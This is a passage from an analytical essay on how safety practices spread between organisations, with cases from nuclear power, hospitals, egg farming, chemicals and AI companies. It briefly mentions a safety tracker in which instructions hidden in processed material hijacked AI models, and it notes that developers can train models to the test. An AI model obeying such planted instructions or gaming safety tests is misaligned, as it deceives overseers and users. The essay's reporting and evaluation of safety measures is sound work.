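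Cancellation had a large effect in computing, electronics and medical instruments, where one product may depend on many patents with different owners. It had no detectable effect in drugs, chemicals and mechanical technology. The increase came entirely from cancelling large companies' patents, and small firms did most of the new work. Galasso and Schankerman attribute this to failed licence negotiations. An owner who doesn't know how much the invention is worth to a small firm may ask for more than the firm can pay.

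SawStop doesn't fit this pattern, since a small company owned the patents and large ones wanted to use them. The estimate also concerns new inventions, measured by citations, so it could miss a patent's effect on the adoption of a finished safety device. It doesn't show that society would be better off without patents, because the inventors all expected to be able to get one. The finding is more worrying for AI, because AI belongs to the fields where patents blocked the most later work, and a few large companies do much of the research.

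### Who keeps the gain from adopting

Even when a practice is free to copy, an organisation has to pay to adopt it, and the benefits may take years to arrive. Farmers face the same problem when they improve their soil. Suppose that planting trees costs a farmer $100 and brings in an extra $20 a year for ten years. If he is certain to keep the field, he gets back $200. If he has a 20 percent chance of losing it each year before the harvest, he can expect only about $71, so he is better off not planting.

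Timothy Besley's *Property Rights and Investment Incentives* (1995) tested this idea in two parts of Ghana. For each field, Besley counted the farmer's rights, such as the right to sell it, rent it out or leave it to an heir, and noted whether the farmer needed the family's approval. In Wassa, a cocoa-growing area, farmers were more likely to plant trees on fields where they had more rights. In Anloga, where farmers grew shallots and improved their land in other ways, such as drainage, the results were less clear. Planting trees can also strengthen a farmer's claim to land, so the planting may have led to the rights. Besley tried to correct for this using information such as how the farmer had acquired the field. That works only if, for example, inherited fields don't attract more investment for some other reason.

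Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry's *The Profits of Power* (2008) looked at Akwapim, another part of Ghana, where farmers grow maize and cassava and restore the soil by leaving it fallow. A farmer with a weak claim to a field risks losing it to somebody else while it lies fallow. People who held local political office had more secure claims, left their land fallow for longer and had substantially larger harvests. Individual farmers also fallowed most on the fields where their claims were strongest. This is the study's most convincing evidence, because differences in skill or wealth between farmers can't explain it.

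Neither study involves safety, but many people who work on safety have something like insecure tenure. A responsible-AI team that expects managers to disband it within a year has little reason to start an incident database that will be useful in three years. Producing a quick report serves the team's own interests better. Giving the team a fixed budget for several years may therefore achieve more than offering it a bonus.

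Companies can also lose the gain to outsiders. If one AI developer prevents a disaster, its competitors keep the public's trust without having done the work. A lawyer may use a company's honest records of near misses against it in court, which leaves the company worse off for having kept them. A company has a firmer claim to the gain if a long contract with a customer requires the practice, or if it holds a certificate that only adopters can get. Developers also replace their models every few months, so they have more reason to invest in a test that will work on the next model than in one they will have to rebuild.

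### What AI companies share and what they keep

AI companies and public institutes have given away many safety tools. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, software for running tests on models, and Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside its smaller open models. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to rules the user writes. Researchers have also published the basic methods for training models on human feedback.

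No AI developer is publicly known to have used a patent on a safety method to block a competitor. OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, with exceptions for those who threaten or harm it. The SawStop case is a reason to read the exceptions in such promises carefully. For now, though, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than patents to the spread of safety methods in AI.

Developers usually don't disclose the exact questions they use to test for knowledge of biological weapons, the examples they train their filters on, or the details of how they protect their models from theft. Much of this secrecy is justified. A list of dangerous questions could guide an attacker, and a model that has seen a test during training may pass it without being safe. Someone with a copy of a filter can privately try thousands of prompts on it until one gets through.

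Other secrets protect a commercial advantage. When OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in 2024, it hid the model's full working from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Competitors could have used the working to train their own models. But it also helps outsiders check for deception, so hiding it made independent safety research harder. Safety and capability are often difficult to separate. Training on human feedback improved both, for example, and when a test shows that a model is good at hacking, competitors also learn that this skill is possible.

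A company can still gain by sharing a safety method. Suppose a serious accident at a competitor would cost every developer $2 billion in lost sales and new restrictions. If sharing the method reduced the chance of such an accident by one percentage point, the company that shared it would save an expected $20 million. Outside users also find faults and fix them for free. And if customers or regulators later adopt the method as a standard, the company that wrote it already complies. These gains are largest when the method has little effect on which product customers choose, as with Volvo's seat belt.

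### Publish, license or keep in-house

For most safety practices, publishing is the best choice. It reaches companies the champion has never heard of, lets others improve the practice, and makes it much harder for anyone else to patent the idea later. Publication works best when it includes enough detail for others to copy the practice, including the forms, the code and an honest account of what went wrong. But Volvo's experience suggests that the champion will still need evidence that the practice works, and possibly a law requiring it.

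Licensing makes sense when a practice needs continuing support that somebody has to pay for, such as training or regular updates. It can also stop people from using the practice's name for a diluted version. The owner should fix the terms before others depend on the practice, offer them to everyone and put them in a binding contract. If the owner competes with the users, it would be safer to hand the rights to an independent body, because the owner will be more tempted to refuse licences as its own sales grow.

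A company is right to keep a practice in-house when the details would help an attacker, spoil a test or give away a dangerous capability. Even then, it can often publish the general method and hold back the rest. Computer security firms already give general advice to the public and share sensitive details in small groups. AI developers could do the same through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, provided they stay within competition law. The champion should also write down why each detail is secret and set a date to reconsider, since a retired test may be safe to publish.

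## Status and group pride as reasons to adopt

Volvo earned no licence fees from its seat belt, but it gained a reputation for safety. A reputation is a form of status, which depends on what other people think. But group pride can motivate people to adopt a practice even if nobody outside the group finds out.

A hospital might adopt a surgical checklist for status, because its director wants the hospital to rise in a published ranking, or out of group pride, because its surgical team would be ashamed to work without one. Status depends on what others can see, so it does little to encourage practices that stay hidden. It is also partly competitive, because only one hospital can come first, whereas a whole profession can take pride in a practice if its members agree that it is part of doing the job properly. In real organisations, the two motives are usually mixed with each other and with financial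 ones.

### Stars for hairdressers in Zambia

In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) separated the effect of recognition from that of cash in a year-long experiment in Lusaka, Zambia. A public health organisation there was recruiting hairdressers and barbers to tell customers about HIV and sell them female condoms. The researchers marked out 205 small neighbourhoods and randomly assigned each to one of four reward schemes. A total of 771 stylists attended the training.

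One group worked as volunteers. A second kept 10 percent of the retail price of each pack, and a third kept 90 percent. The fourth group received no money, only a thermometer-shaped chart to display in the salon, like the ones charities use in appeals. Stylists in this group earned a star on the chart for each pack they sold. The chart described the total as the stylist's contribution to the health of the community.

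| Reward for each pack of two | Estimated condoms sold in a year if all 771 stylists had this reward |
|---|---|
| None | 10,686 |
| 10 percent of the price | 11,938 |
| 90 percent of the price | 12,504 |
| A star on the chart | 22,496 |

Cash made no statistically significant difference to sales. Stars roughly doubled them, and the effect lasted all year, so novelty can't explain it. To test whether the chart worked as an advertisement, the researchers later gave half of the other salons a chart that looked the same but showed average sales instead of the salon's own. It had no effect. The scheme also promised a certificate, awarded at a ceremony, to anyone who sold more than 216 packs, but only one stylist did.

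Status seems to be part of the explanation. The stars raised a stylist's yearly sales by 7.7 packs on average, and by about one more pack for every extra salon in the neighbourhood on the same scheme. The number of neighbours did not affect how stylists responded to cash, which makes it less likely that busy areas were simply better places to sell.

Caring about the cause seems to have mattered too. During the training, each stylist received 12,500 kwacha, about the price of four haircuts, and could give any part of it to a charity for AIDS patients. Stylists who gave more than the median and then earned stars sold 10 more packs than less generous volunteers, while less generous stylists who earned stars sold only 4.3 more. The difference is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Concern for a cause is closer to pride than to status, but it is an individual's feeling, so the experiment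 is weak evidence about pride in a group.

It is also weak evidence that recognition beats money in general, because the sums were tiny. Even the most successful fifth of sellers on the 90 percent scheme made only 3.5 percent of their income from condoms. The poorest stylists did respond to cash. In *No margin, no mission?*, a VoxEU summary of the research, the researchers accept that recognition is of limited use where performance pay makes up much of a worker's income. More than half of the stylists on the star scheme sold nothing beyond the 12 packs that everyone had to buy at the start.

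The health organisation could count every pack. Anyone who wants to reward a safety practice in the same way needs something just as easy to count, and accidents that didn't happen are harder to count than packs.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies had good reason to cooperate, because another accident at any one plant could have ruined them all. The title of Rees's book about how the industry changed, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to that shared danger.

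In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described INPO's methods because it wanted to know whether oil companies could copy them. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site, examining maintenance, training and engineering and watching operators handle simulated emergencies. A third of the team were permanent inspectors. The rest were on loan from the industry, many for that inspection only, and these short-term inspectors could not come from the company being inspected.

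Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference held most years in November, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 companies into a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

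The meeting appealed to executives' concern for status, and the exchange of inspectors probably built group pride. An engineer who spends two weeks assessing another company's plant, and later has engineers from elsewhere assess his own, learns what the best people in the trade expect. INPO also kept the grades from the public, so an executive with a bad plant lost face only in front of people who understood the problem and could lend staff to fix it.

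Executives took INPO seriously. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). He said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors, but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output in the early 1980s and more than 91 percent by 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from six per plant each year to none at most plants. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates fell to about a seventh of their 1980s level.

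### How much of the improvement was due to status

The industry's mutual insurer could see INPO's grades, and it charged less to insure plants with good ones. It also required companies to be active members of INPO or to show that they had equivalent oversight. A chief executive who dreaded the November meeting therefore had a financial reason to improve as well.

Companies could also make money by running their plants well. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (Picker 2011) summarises research by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who linked deregulation and mergers to a gain of 10 percentage points in operating efficiency. A typical plant made about $120,000 in profit from each extra hour of operation. One percentage point of capacity factor is about 88 hours a year, so each point was worth more than $10 million a year. Even if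 every plant had gained the full 10 points, that would be only a little over a third of the rise since the early 1980s.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. But the company's leaders kept their jobs until 1988, after the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down and an INPO panel had condemned the plan for restarting it. The case established INPO's reputation within the industry. It also suggests that peer disapproval was not enough to change a stubborn company until the regulator acted.

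INPO did not prevent every serious lapse. In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. Congress's audit office, the GAO, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force blamed the regulator, the owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. Sharing such experience was one of INPO's main jobs.

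Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no group of plants with the same regulator and insurer but without INPO's grades. Status probably made executives more attentive than a discount on their premiums would have, because they had to answer in person to people whose opinion they valued. Much of the evidence for this comes from the executives, who were describing an institution they owned and were proud of. Expecting the same results from grades that no insurer or regulator backs would be a mistake.

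Other industries would also struggle to copy the conditions. James Ellis, who ran INPO until 2012, lists several of them in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). The power companies had been through the same crisis. They served different regions, so they competed less than most firms. They used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other.

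### Infections in Michigan's intensive care units

The best-known case for group pride comes from a programme to reduce bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes that staff place in a large vein. Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues asked intensive care units in Michigan to follow five measures:

- Wash hands before inserting the catheter.
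- Use full sterile coverings, including a gown, a mask and a large drape.
- Clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine.
- Avoid the vein in the groin where possible.
- Remove catheters as soon as the patient no longer needs them.

A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Each unit also received regular reports of its own infection rates.

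*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports results from 103 intensive care units. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. A small unit can record zero in a single quarter by luck, so the mean is a better guide. It fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no control group.

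*Explaining Michigan* (2011), by the sociologist Mary Dixon-Woods and four colleagues, disputes the common view that the checklist explained the programme's results. In their account, hospitals joined partly because so many others were joining. The units then formed a close network in which staff compared notes and did not want to let each other down. Staff had tended to accept infections as an unavoidable risk of treating very sick people, but during the programme they came to see them as their own failure, and one they could put right. Monthly figures made it hard for a unit to pretend it was doing well when it wasn't.

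This explanation is plausible, but the researchers worked it out after the programme had succeeded, and two of them, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, had helped to run it. A randomised trial of 45 intensive care units in two American hospital groups, published by Jill Marsteller and colleagues in 2012, gives firmer evidence that the programme itself works. Infections fell from 4.48 to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days in the units that started first, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in those still waiting. The package included both the five measures and the efforts to improve teamwork, so the trial cannot show how much the sense of shared failure contributed.

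### England tries to match Michigan

England tried to repeat the success in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011, in a programme called Matching Michigan. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that infection rates in adult units fell by 60 percent. But units joined in stages, and rates were also falling in units that had not yet joined. Rates did not fall any faster once a unit joined.

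For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units, 17 of which had taken part in the Matching Michigan programme. Units outside the programme were already using similar sets of measures, so there was less left for it to change. It had little impact in 11 of the participating units, where staff mostly collected the data. English hospitals had been through years of government campaigns against infection, and many staff may have seen the programme as another one. Units also differed in how they detected and reported infections, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

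The measures had probably already spread in England, so units that joined later had less to gain, and the English result doesn't show that the measures fail. It does suggest that organisers cannot create group pride by handing out forms and training slides. In Dixon-Woods's account, the Michigan units regarded the programme as their own. An organiser who wants the same effect elsewhere should first find out what staff already do and whether they think they have a problem.

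### When pride works against adoption

A team that is proud of its work may reject a practice because somebody else invented it, which managers call "not invented here". In *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1982), Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied 50 research and development teams at a large American company. A team's performance improved until its members had been together for about a year and a half on average, then levelled off, and had clearly declined by five years. Longer-established teams also communicated less with colleagues and outside experts. Katz and Allen suggested that such teams come to believe they have a monopoly on knowledge of their field. They did not observe teams rejecting particular ideas, so the study is better evidence that long-established teams become isolated than that they reject ideas out of pride.

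Status can also lead people to value outsiders' ideas over their colleagues' ideas. In *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (2003), Tanya Menon and Jeffrey Pfeffer described managers at the restaurant chain Fresh Choice who admired the ideas of a competitor, Zoopa, but valued those ideas less after Fresh Choice bought it. Menon and Pfeffer argued that learning from a competitor can look enterprising, while learning from a colleague means admitting that the colleague is ahead. A safety practice may therefore spread more easily between companies than between departments of the same company.

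A champion can reduce this resistance by letting each adopter rename the practice and change the details. AI companies have done something similar with their policies on catastrophic risks, which Anthropic calls a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. But a proud team may alter the part that makes the practice work. Pronovost's programme would have been much less effective if doctors could have removed the nurses' power to stop them. It is sensible to tell adopters in advance which parts they can change.

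### Grading AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a safety report card on AI companies about twice a year. For the latest edition, the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, covering topics such as testing for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very capable systems.

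| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. The institute had added indicators on military use and major incidents, so a harder test may explain part of the decline. But if companies were competing hard for grades, more of them would probably have improved.

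A company can also keep its rank while it weakens its promises. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic still came first, and Meta rose two places. When several leaders retreat together, none of them falls behind the others. INPO guarded against this by grading plants against a standard of excellence, and by having an insurer that cared about the grade itself. The Index also uses absolute standards, but news reports tend to lead with who came first.

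Meta's record is the most encouraging. IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024) reports that Meta failed the first Index. Meta has since published a fuller safety framework and climbed to a D+. But the institute notes that several companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law is at least as good an explanation as the grades. The grades don't show that any company changed a practice because of the Index.

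Ratings have changed conduct in other fields. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings from an agency advising ethical investors. Companies with poor ratings later improved more than the others. Most of the difference came from heavily regulated industries and from companies that could improve cheaply, so the ratings seem to have worked best where other conditions already favoured improvement.

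In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler compared Wisconsin hospitals whose performance scores were published with others that received their scores privately or received none. The hospitals with published scores did more to improve the areas in which they had scored badly. A private score can appeal to pride but does not affect a hospital's public standing, so this is some evidence that status is a separate motive. However, the researchers did not choose at random which hospitals had their scores published.

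Researchers could run a similar test for AI. The Index gives each company specific recommendations, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Researchers could check whether companies adopted the practices it recommended to them sooner than comparable practices it did not, leaving out any that a law was about to require.

Newer rankings cover models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In the same week, the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 tests. In one, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to process. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against the best model, from Google, and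 94.3 percent of the time against the worst, from Nvidia.

Such scores may influence developers more than a letter grade does. An engineering team can see exactly what it failed, fix it and report a better score with the next release. Customers also care about the result, so developers have both status and profit as reasons to improve it. But a team can raise its score by training a model for the test. Neither ranking of models covers how a company makes decisions or treats staff who raise concerns.

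### Recruits and the "race to the top"

Researchers who can build the most capable models are scarce, and many of them care about safety. They also hear from friends inside each company about how it behaves, so they are better informed than the public. A developer may adopt a safety practice to attract these researchers, even if customers don't notice it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes status in his case for a "race to the top", in which one company sets an example and competitive pressure leads others to follow it. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he cited interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Anthropic invested in it before it had any commercial use, and some researchers joined for that reason. Amodei said he encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and that other companies then built interpretability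 teams. Anthropic lost an advantage in recruiting, but more people were working on the problem.

The example is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had an interpretability team before Anthropic existed, and its leader, Chris Olah, left to help found Anthropic. Interpretability research was also producing better results by then, which would have attracted investment anyway. Movement between companies doesn't show why people move, either. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, but they may have moved for pay, colleagues or the prospect of a rising share price. That year Meta recruited researchers from rivals with better safety grades, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

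Resignations are a more direct signal, because people who leave sometimes explain why in public. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026 and warning of risks. Such departures embarrass an employer and may make hiring harder. They also remove the people most likely to push for safety practices there.

Critics think competition mostly discourages companies from adopting safety practices. An article in Lawfare argues that rivalry between AI companies is producing a race to the bottom on safety, citing the resignations as a sign. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan (*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026) that people inside the companies feel trapped because a company that stopped would lose out to its competitors. He wants binding standards for everyone.

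Both sides may be right about different practices. By July 2026 the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, which cost little and which outsiders can read. Over the same period they had weakened their promises to pause, and pausing could make a company fall behind its competitors. Status seems strong enough to spread visible, cheap practices, much as Karnofsky expects cheap safeguards to spread, but nobody has shown that it can make an AI company accept a large commercial loss.

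A promise made in September 2026 may provide a better test. Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same". The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also endorsed the essay. A race to the top would start this way, with one leader making a public commitment and a rival quickly matching it. But paper adoption would look the same at this stage, because agreeing in public requires almost nothing of a company until the evaluators arrive.

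Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about what AI companies can learn from nuclear power and aviation. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that voluntary bodies can do useful safety work. The Frontier Model Forum could copy INPO's private meeting, since there are few enough leading developers for their heads to meet around one table. But the developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would have less reason than the power companies to be frank with each other. Membership is also voluntary, and according to Lawfare, xAI is the only major developer that has not joined.

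Companies could find out fairly cheaply how much safety matters to recruits. Each could ask candidates who turned it down what their main reason was, and an independent body could collect the answers and publish the totals. If many candidates named a particular practice, such as outside testing before release, a champion of that practice could show the figure to managers who care more about hiring than about safety.

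## Reaching the last holdouts

In the 1880s, most American cities gave public jobs to supporters of the party that had won the last election. Civil service reformers wanted cities to hire by examination instead, and to stop dismissing people for their politics. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tracked the reform in 167 cities between 1880 and 1935, in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983). A few states, including New York and Massachusetts, ordered their cities to adopt it. Those cities adopted it much faster than cities elsewhere, some of which still had not done so fifty years later.

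Where cities could choose whether to adopt civil service reform, their reasons for adopting it seem to have changed. Until about 1915, a city's circumstances helped predict whether it would adopt the reform. Cities with many immigrants, for instance, were more likely to, probably because party bosses relied on immigrants' votes and reformers there had more to fight. After that, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities were solving a local problem, while the later ones adopted the reform because people had come to expect it of a well-run city.

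The conclusion about the later cities rests on finding no pattern, and those cities may have had local reasons that nobody measured. The states that ordered the reform may also have been the ones where it was already popular, which would explain some of the speed of adoption. But the study suggests that some organisations can hold out for decades despite both local need and other people's expectations.

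### Why the usual motives stop working

The organisations that gain most from a practice tend to adopt it first, so those that remain are mostly ones that would find it harder to adopt or less useful. Adopting it also brings less status once many others have done so. The first hospital to publish its infection rates may get into the newspapers, but the fortieth will not. A holdout may be embarrassed to be among the last, but only if its customers know its name. Group pride does little to motivate a company that doesn't think of itself as part of the group.

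Free-riding becomes more attractive as more companies adopt a safety practice. If nineteen of twenty companies have made an industry safer, the twentieth benefits from the public's trust without paying for the safety measures, and can undercut the others on price.

Some holdouts are right to refuse, like the farmers in dry western Nebraska for whom hybrid corn didn't pay. A champion should therefore find out why an organisation is refusing before trying to force it to change. If the reason is a bad one, somebody has to make refusing worse for the organisation than adopting. Campaigners can embarrass it, its industry can introduce a code of conduct, and a government can pass a law.

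### Cage-free eggs

The best-documented recent campaign of this kind aimed to improve the welfare of hens. It resembles a safety campaign because the company pays for a change that benefits others. Most laying hens in the United States used to live in battery cages, which are too small for them to spread their wings. Campaigners had tried leaflets, street protests and calls for a ban on factory farming. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that they had far more success when they approached grocers and restaurant chains one at a time and asked each to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters might be enough to persuade a company that refusing was bad publicity. After the first few companies agreed, others followed quickly.

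McDonald's made its cage-free pledge in September 2015, and Walmart made one the following April. By the end of 2017, more than 300 American food companies had done so, although the campaign had fewer than 50 full-time staff in the country. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, put the worldwide total at over 2,700. Bollard and Buckland both worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the campaigns.

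The pledges spread fast partly because companies could make them without spending much at first. Most had a deadline of 2025, so an executive who signed in 2016 got the good publicity at once and left most of the expense to a successor.

The share of cage-free pledges that companies have kept depends on whether the count includes pledges not yet due. Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports a 2025 count by the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, which found that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024. Of all 2,700 pledges, they had fulfilled just over 1,400, or about 52 percent. Neither figure accounts for company size, so a small bakery's pledge counts as much as Walmart's.

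The biggest American grocers had 2025 cage-free deadlines, and several gave up. Walmart blamed its customers and suppliers, and Kroger soon followed. Target waited until it could point to bird flu and high egg prices. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) names food manufacturers, such as Land O'Lakes, that have removed their pledges without announcing it. The Humane League, one of the main campaign groups, publishes such lists to keep up the pressure.

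Counting hens gives a better idea of what changed. According to Bollard and Buckland, the cage-free share of American hens rose from about 13 percent to 45 percent in a decade, and the British share from 50 to 82 percent. But some American states had also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the seven with bans in force in mid-2025 hold a little under a quarter of the population. If people there eat as many eggs as other Americans, the laws alone could account for about half of the 45 percent. Bollard and Buckland suspect that the laws explain most of the progress at Walmart, Kroger and the other laggards.

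The campaign has been weakest where there are few campaigners and no laws. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, compares ten multinationals' progress in different regions. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Unilever reached 100 percent in Europe and North America but only 7 percent in Asia and Oceania, and has said it will drop its worldwide target. Part of the problem is that many Asian countries have few cage-free farms, but some of these companies also seem to have kept their promise only where they would have faced consequences for breaking it.

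### How the egg laws came about

California acted well before McDonald's made its pledge. Its voters restricted cages in 2008, and its legislature banned the sale of non-compliant eggs from other states two years later. Massachusetts followed in 2016, and most of the other state laws date from 2018 to 2021. By then many large buyers had already promised to go cage-free, which must have made these later laws easier to pass. Incredible Egg, an egg-industry website, lists ten states with cage-free laws or regulations.

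The threat of a harsh law can also make an industry support a milder one. In Arizona in 2021, campaigners proposed a ballot measure that would have required cage-free housing by May 2023 and made violations a crime. The state's largest egg producer then agreed to back a bill with the same requirement but a 2025 deadline (KJZZ, *Arizona judge rules against cage-free requirements for egg producers*, 2026).

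Once producers have paid to comply, they have a reason to defend the law. Michigan passed its ban in 2019 and gave farms until the end of 2024 to prepare. When the federal government sued to overturn the ban in 2026, the farmers' association sided with the state. Its director told Michigan Public that farmers had spent "millions and millions of dollars" converting their barns (*Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge*, 2026). Without the ban, they would face competition from cheaper caged eggs. The court dismissed the case that October, though an appeal is likely. A similar federal suit against California is continuing, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law* (2026).

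A law can also make a practice cheaper for customers. Bollard and Buckland found that a Target store in Chicago charged $4.69 for its cheapest dozen cage-free eggs and $2.99 for caged ones, although the cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more to produce. In Michigan, where Target couldn't sell caged eggs, it sold cage-free ones for $2.99. Their explanation is that shops can treat cage-free eggs as a premium product only when there are cheaper eggs beside them. This was a spot check of a few chains by supporters of the bans, so it is weak evidence about average prices, but it suggests that the price of a voluntary safety feature may be a poor guide to what it would cost if everyone had to provide it.

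### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because the public did not distinguish much between chemical companies. Canadian producers responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required every member to follow it. The code covered areas such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and transporting chemicals. At first, nobody outside the companies had to check that they complied.

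*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members of the American programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that federal law required plants to report. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for plant size. Members were dirtier than average for their part of the industry, and they improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates suggested they improved more slowly.

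King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let members benefit from the code's good name without doing the work. Suppose twenty equal companies share a reputation. A safety programme costs a company $1 million a year and builds public trust worth $5 million to the industry, spread evenly. A company that acts alone gets back only $250,000. If all twenty act, each gets $5 million for its $1 million, but any one of them could save its $1 million and lose only $250,000. Each company therefore does best by signing the code and leaving the work to others. The companies with the worst records also have the most to gain from membership, which may be why the members were dirtier to begin with.

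Two later papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013 and covering 1988 to 2001, found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* estimated that plants owned by members released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by other companies. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimated that the programme cut accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Companies chose whether to join, so both estimates depend on how well the researchers corrected for that choice.

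If both are right, who bears the harm probably explains the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its workers, while pollution mostly affects people elsewhere. A code with no penalties can still help companies learn to prevent losses they would bear themselves. It seems to do much less to prevent harm to others, which is where an industry most needs a code.

In 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring outside certification of members' safety and environmental management, so the earlier estimates describe the code without independent checks. Certification makes it harder for a company to sign the code and do nothing. But auditors mainly check that the company has procedures and follows them, and a plant can do both and still pollute more than its neighbour. The nuclear industry's INPO had stronger backing, from both an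 insurer and a regulator.

### Seat belts

American cars had seat belts for years before most people wore them. Surveys in 19 cities found that about 14 percent of drivers were belted in 1983. Persuasion had achieved very little. In *A controlled study of the effect of television messages on safety belt use* (1974), Leon Robertson and colleagues showed belt advertisements for nine months on one of a town's two cable television systems. They then watched drivers on the road and traced their number plates to find out which system each household had. The advertisements made no difference to belt use.

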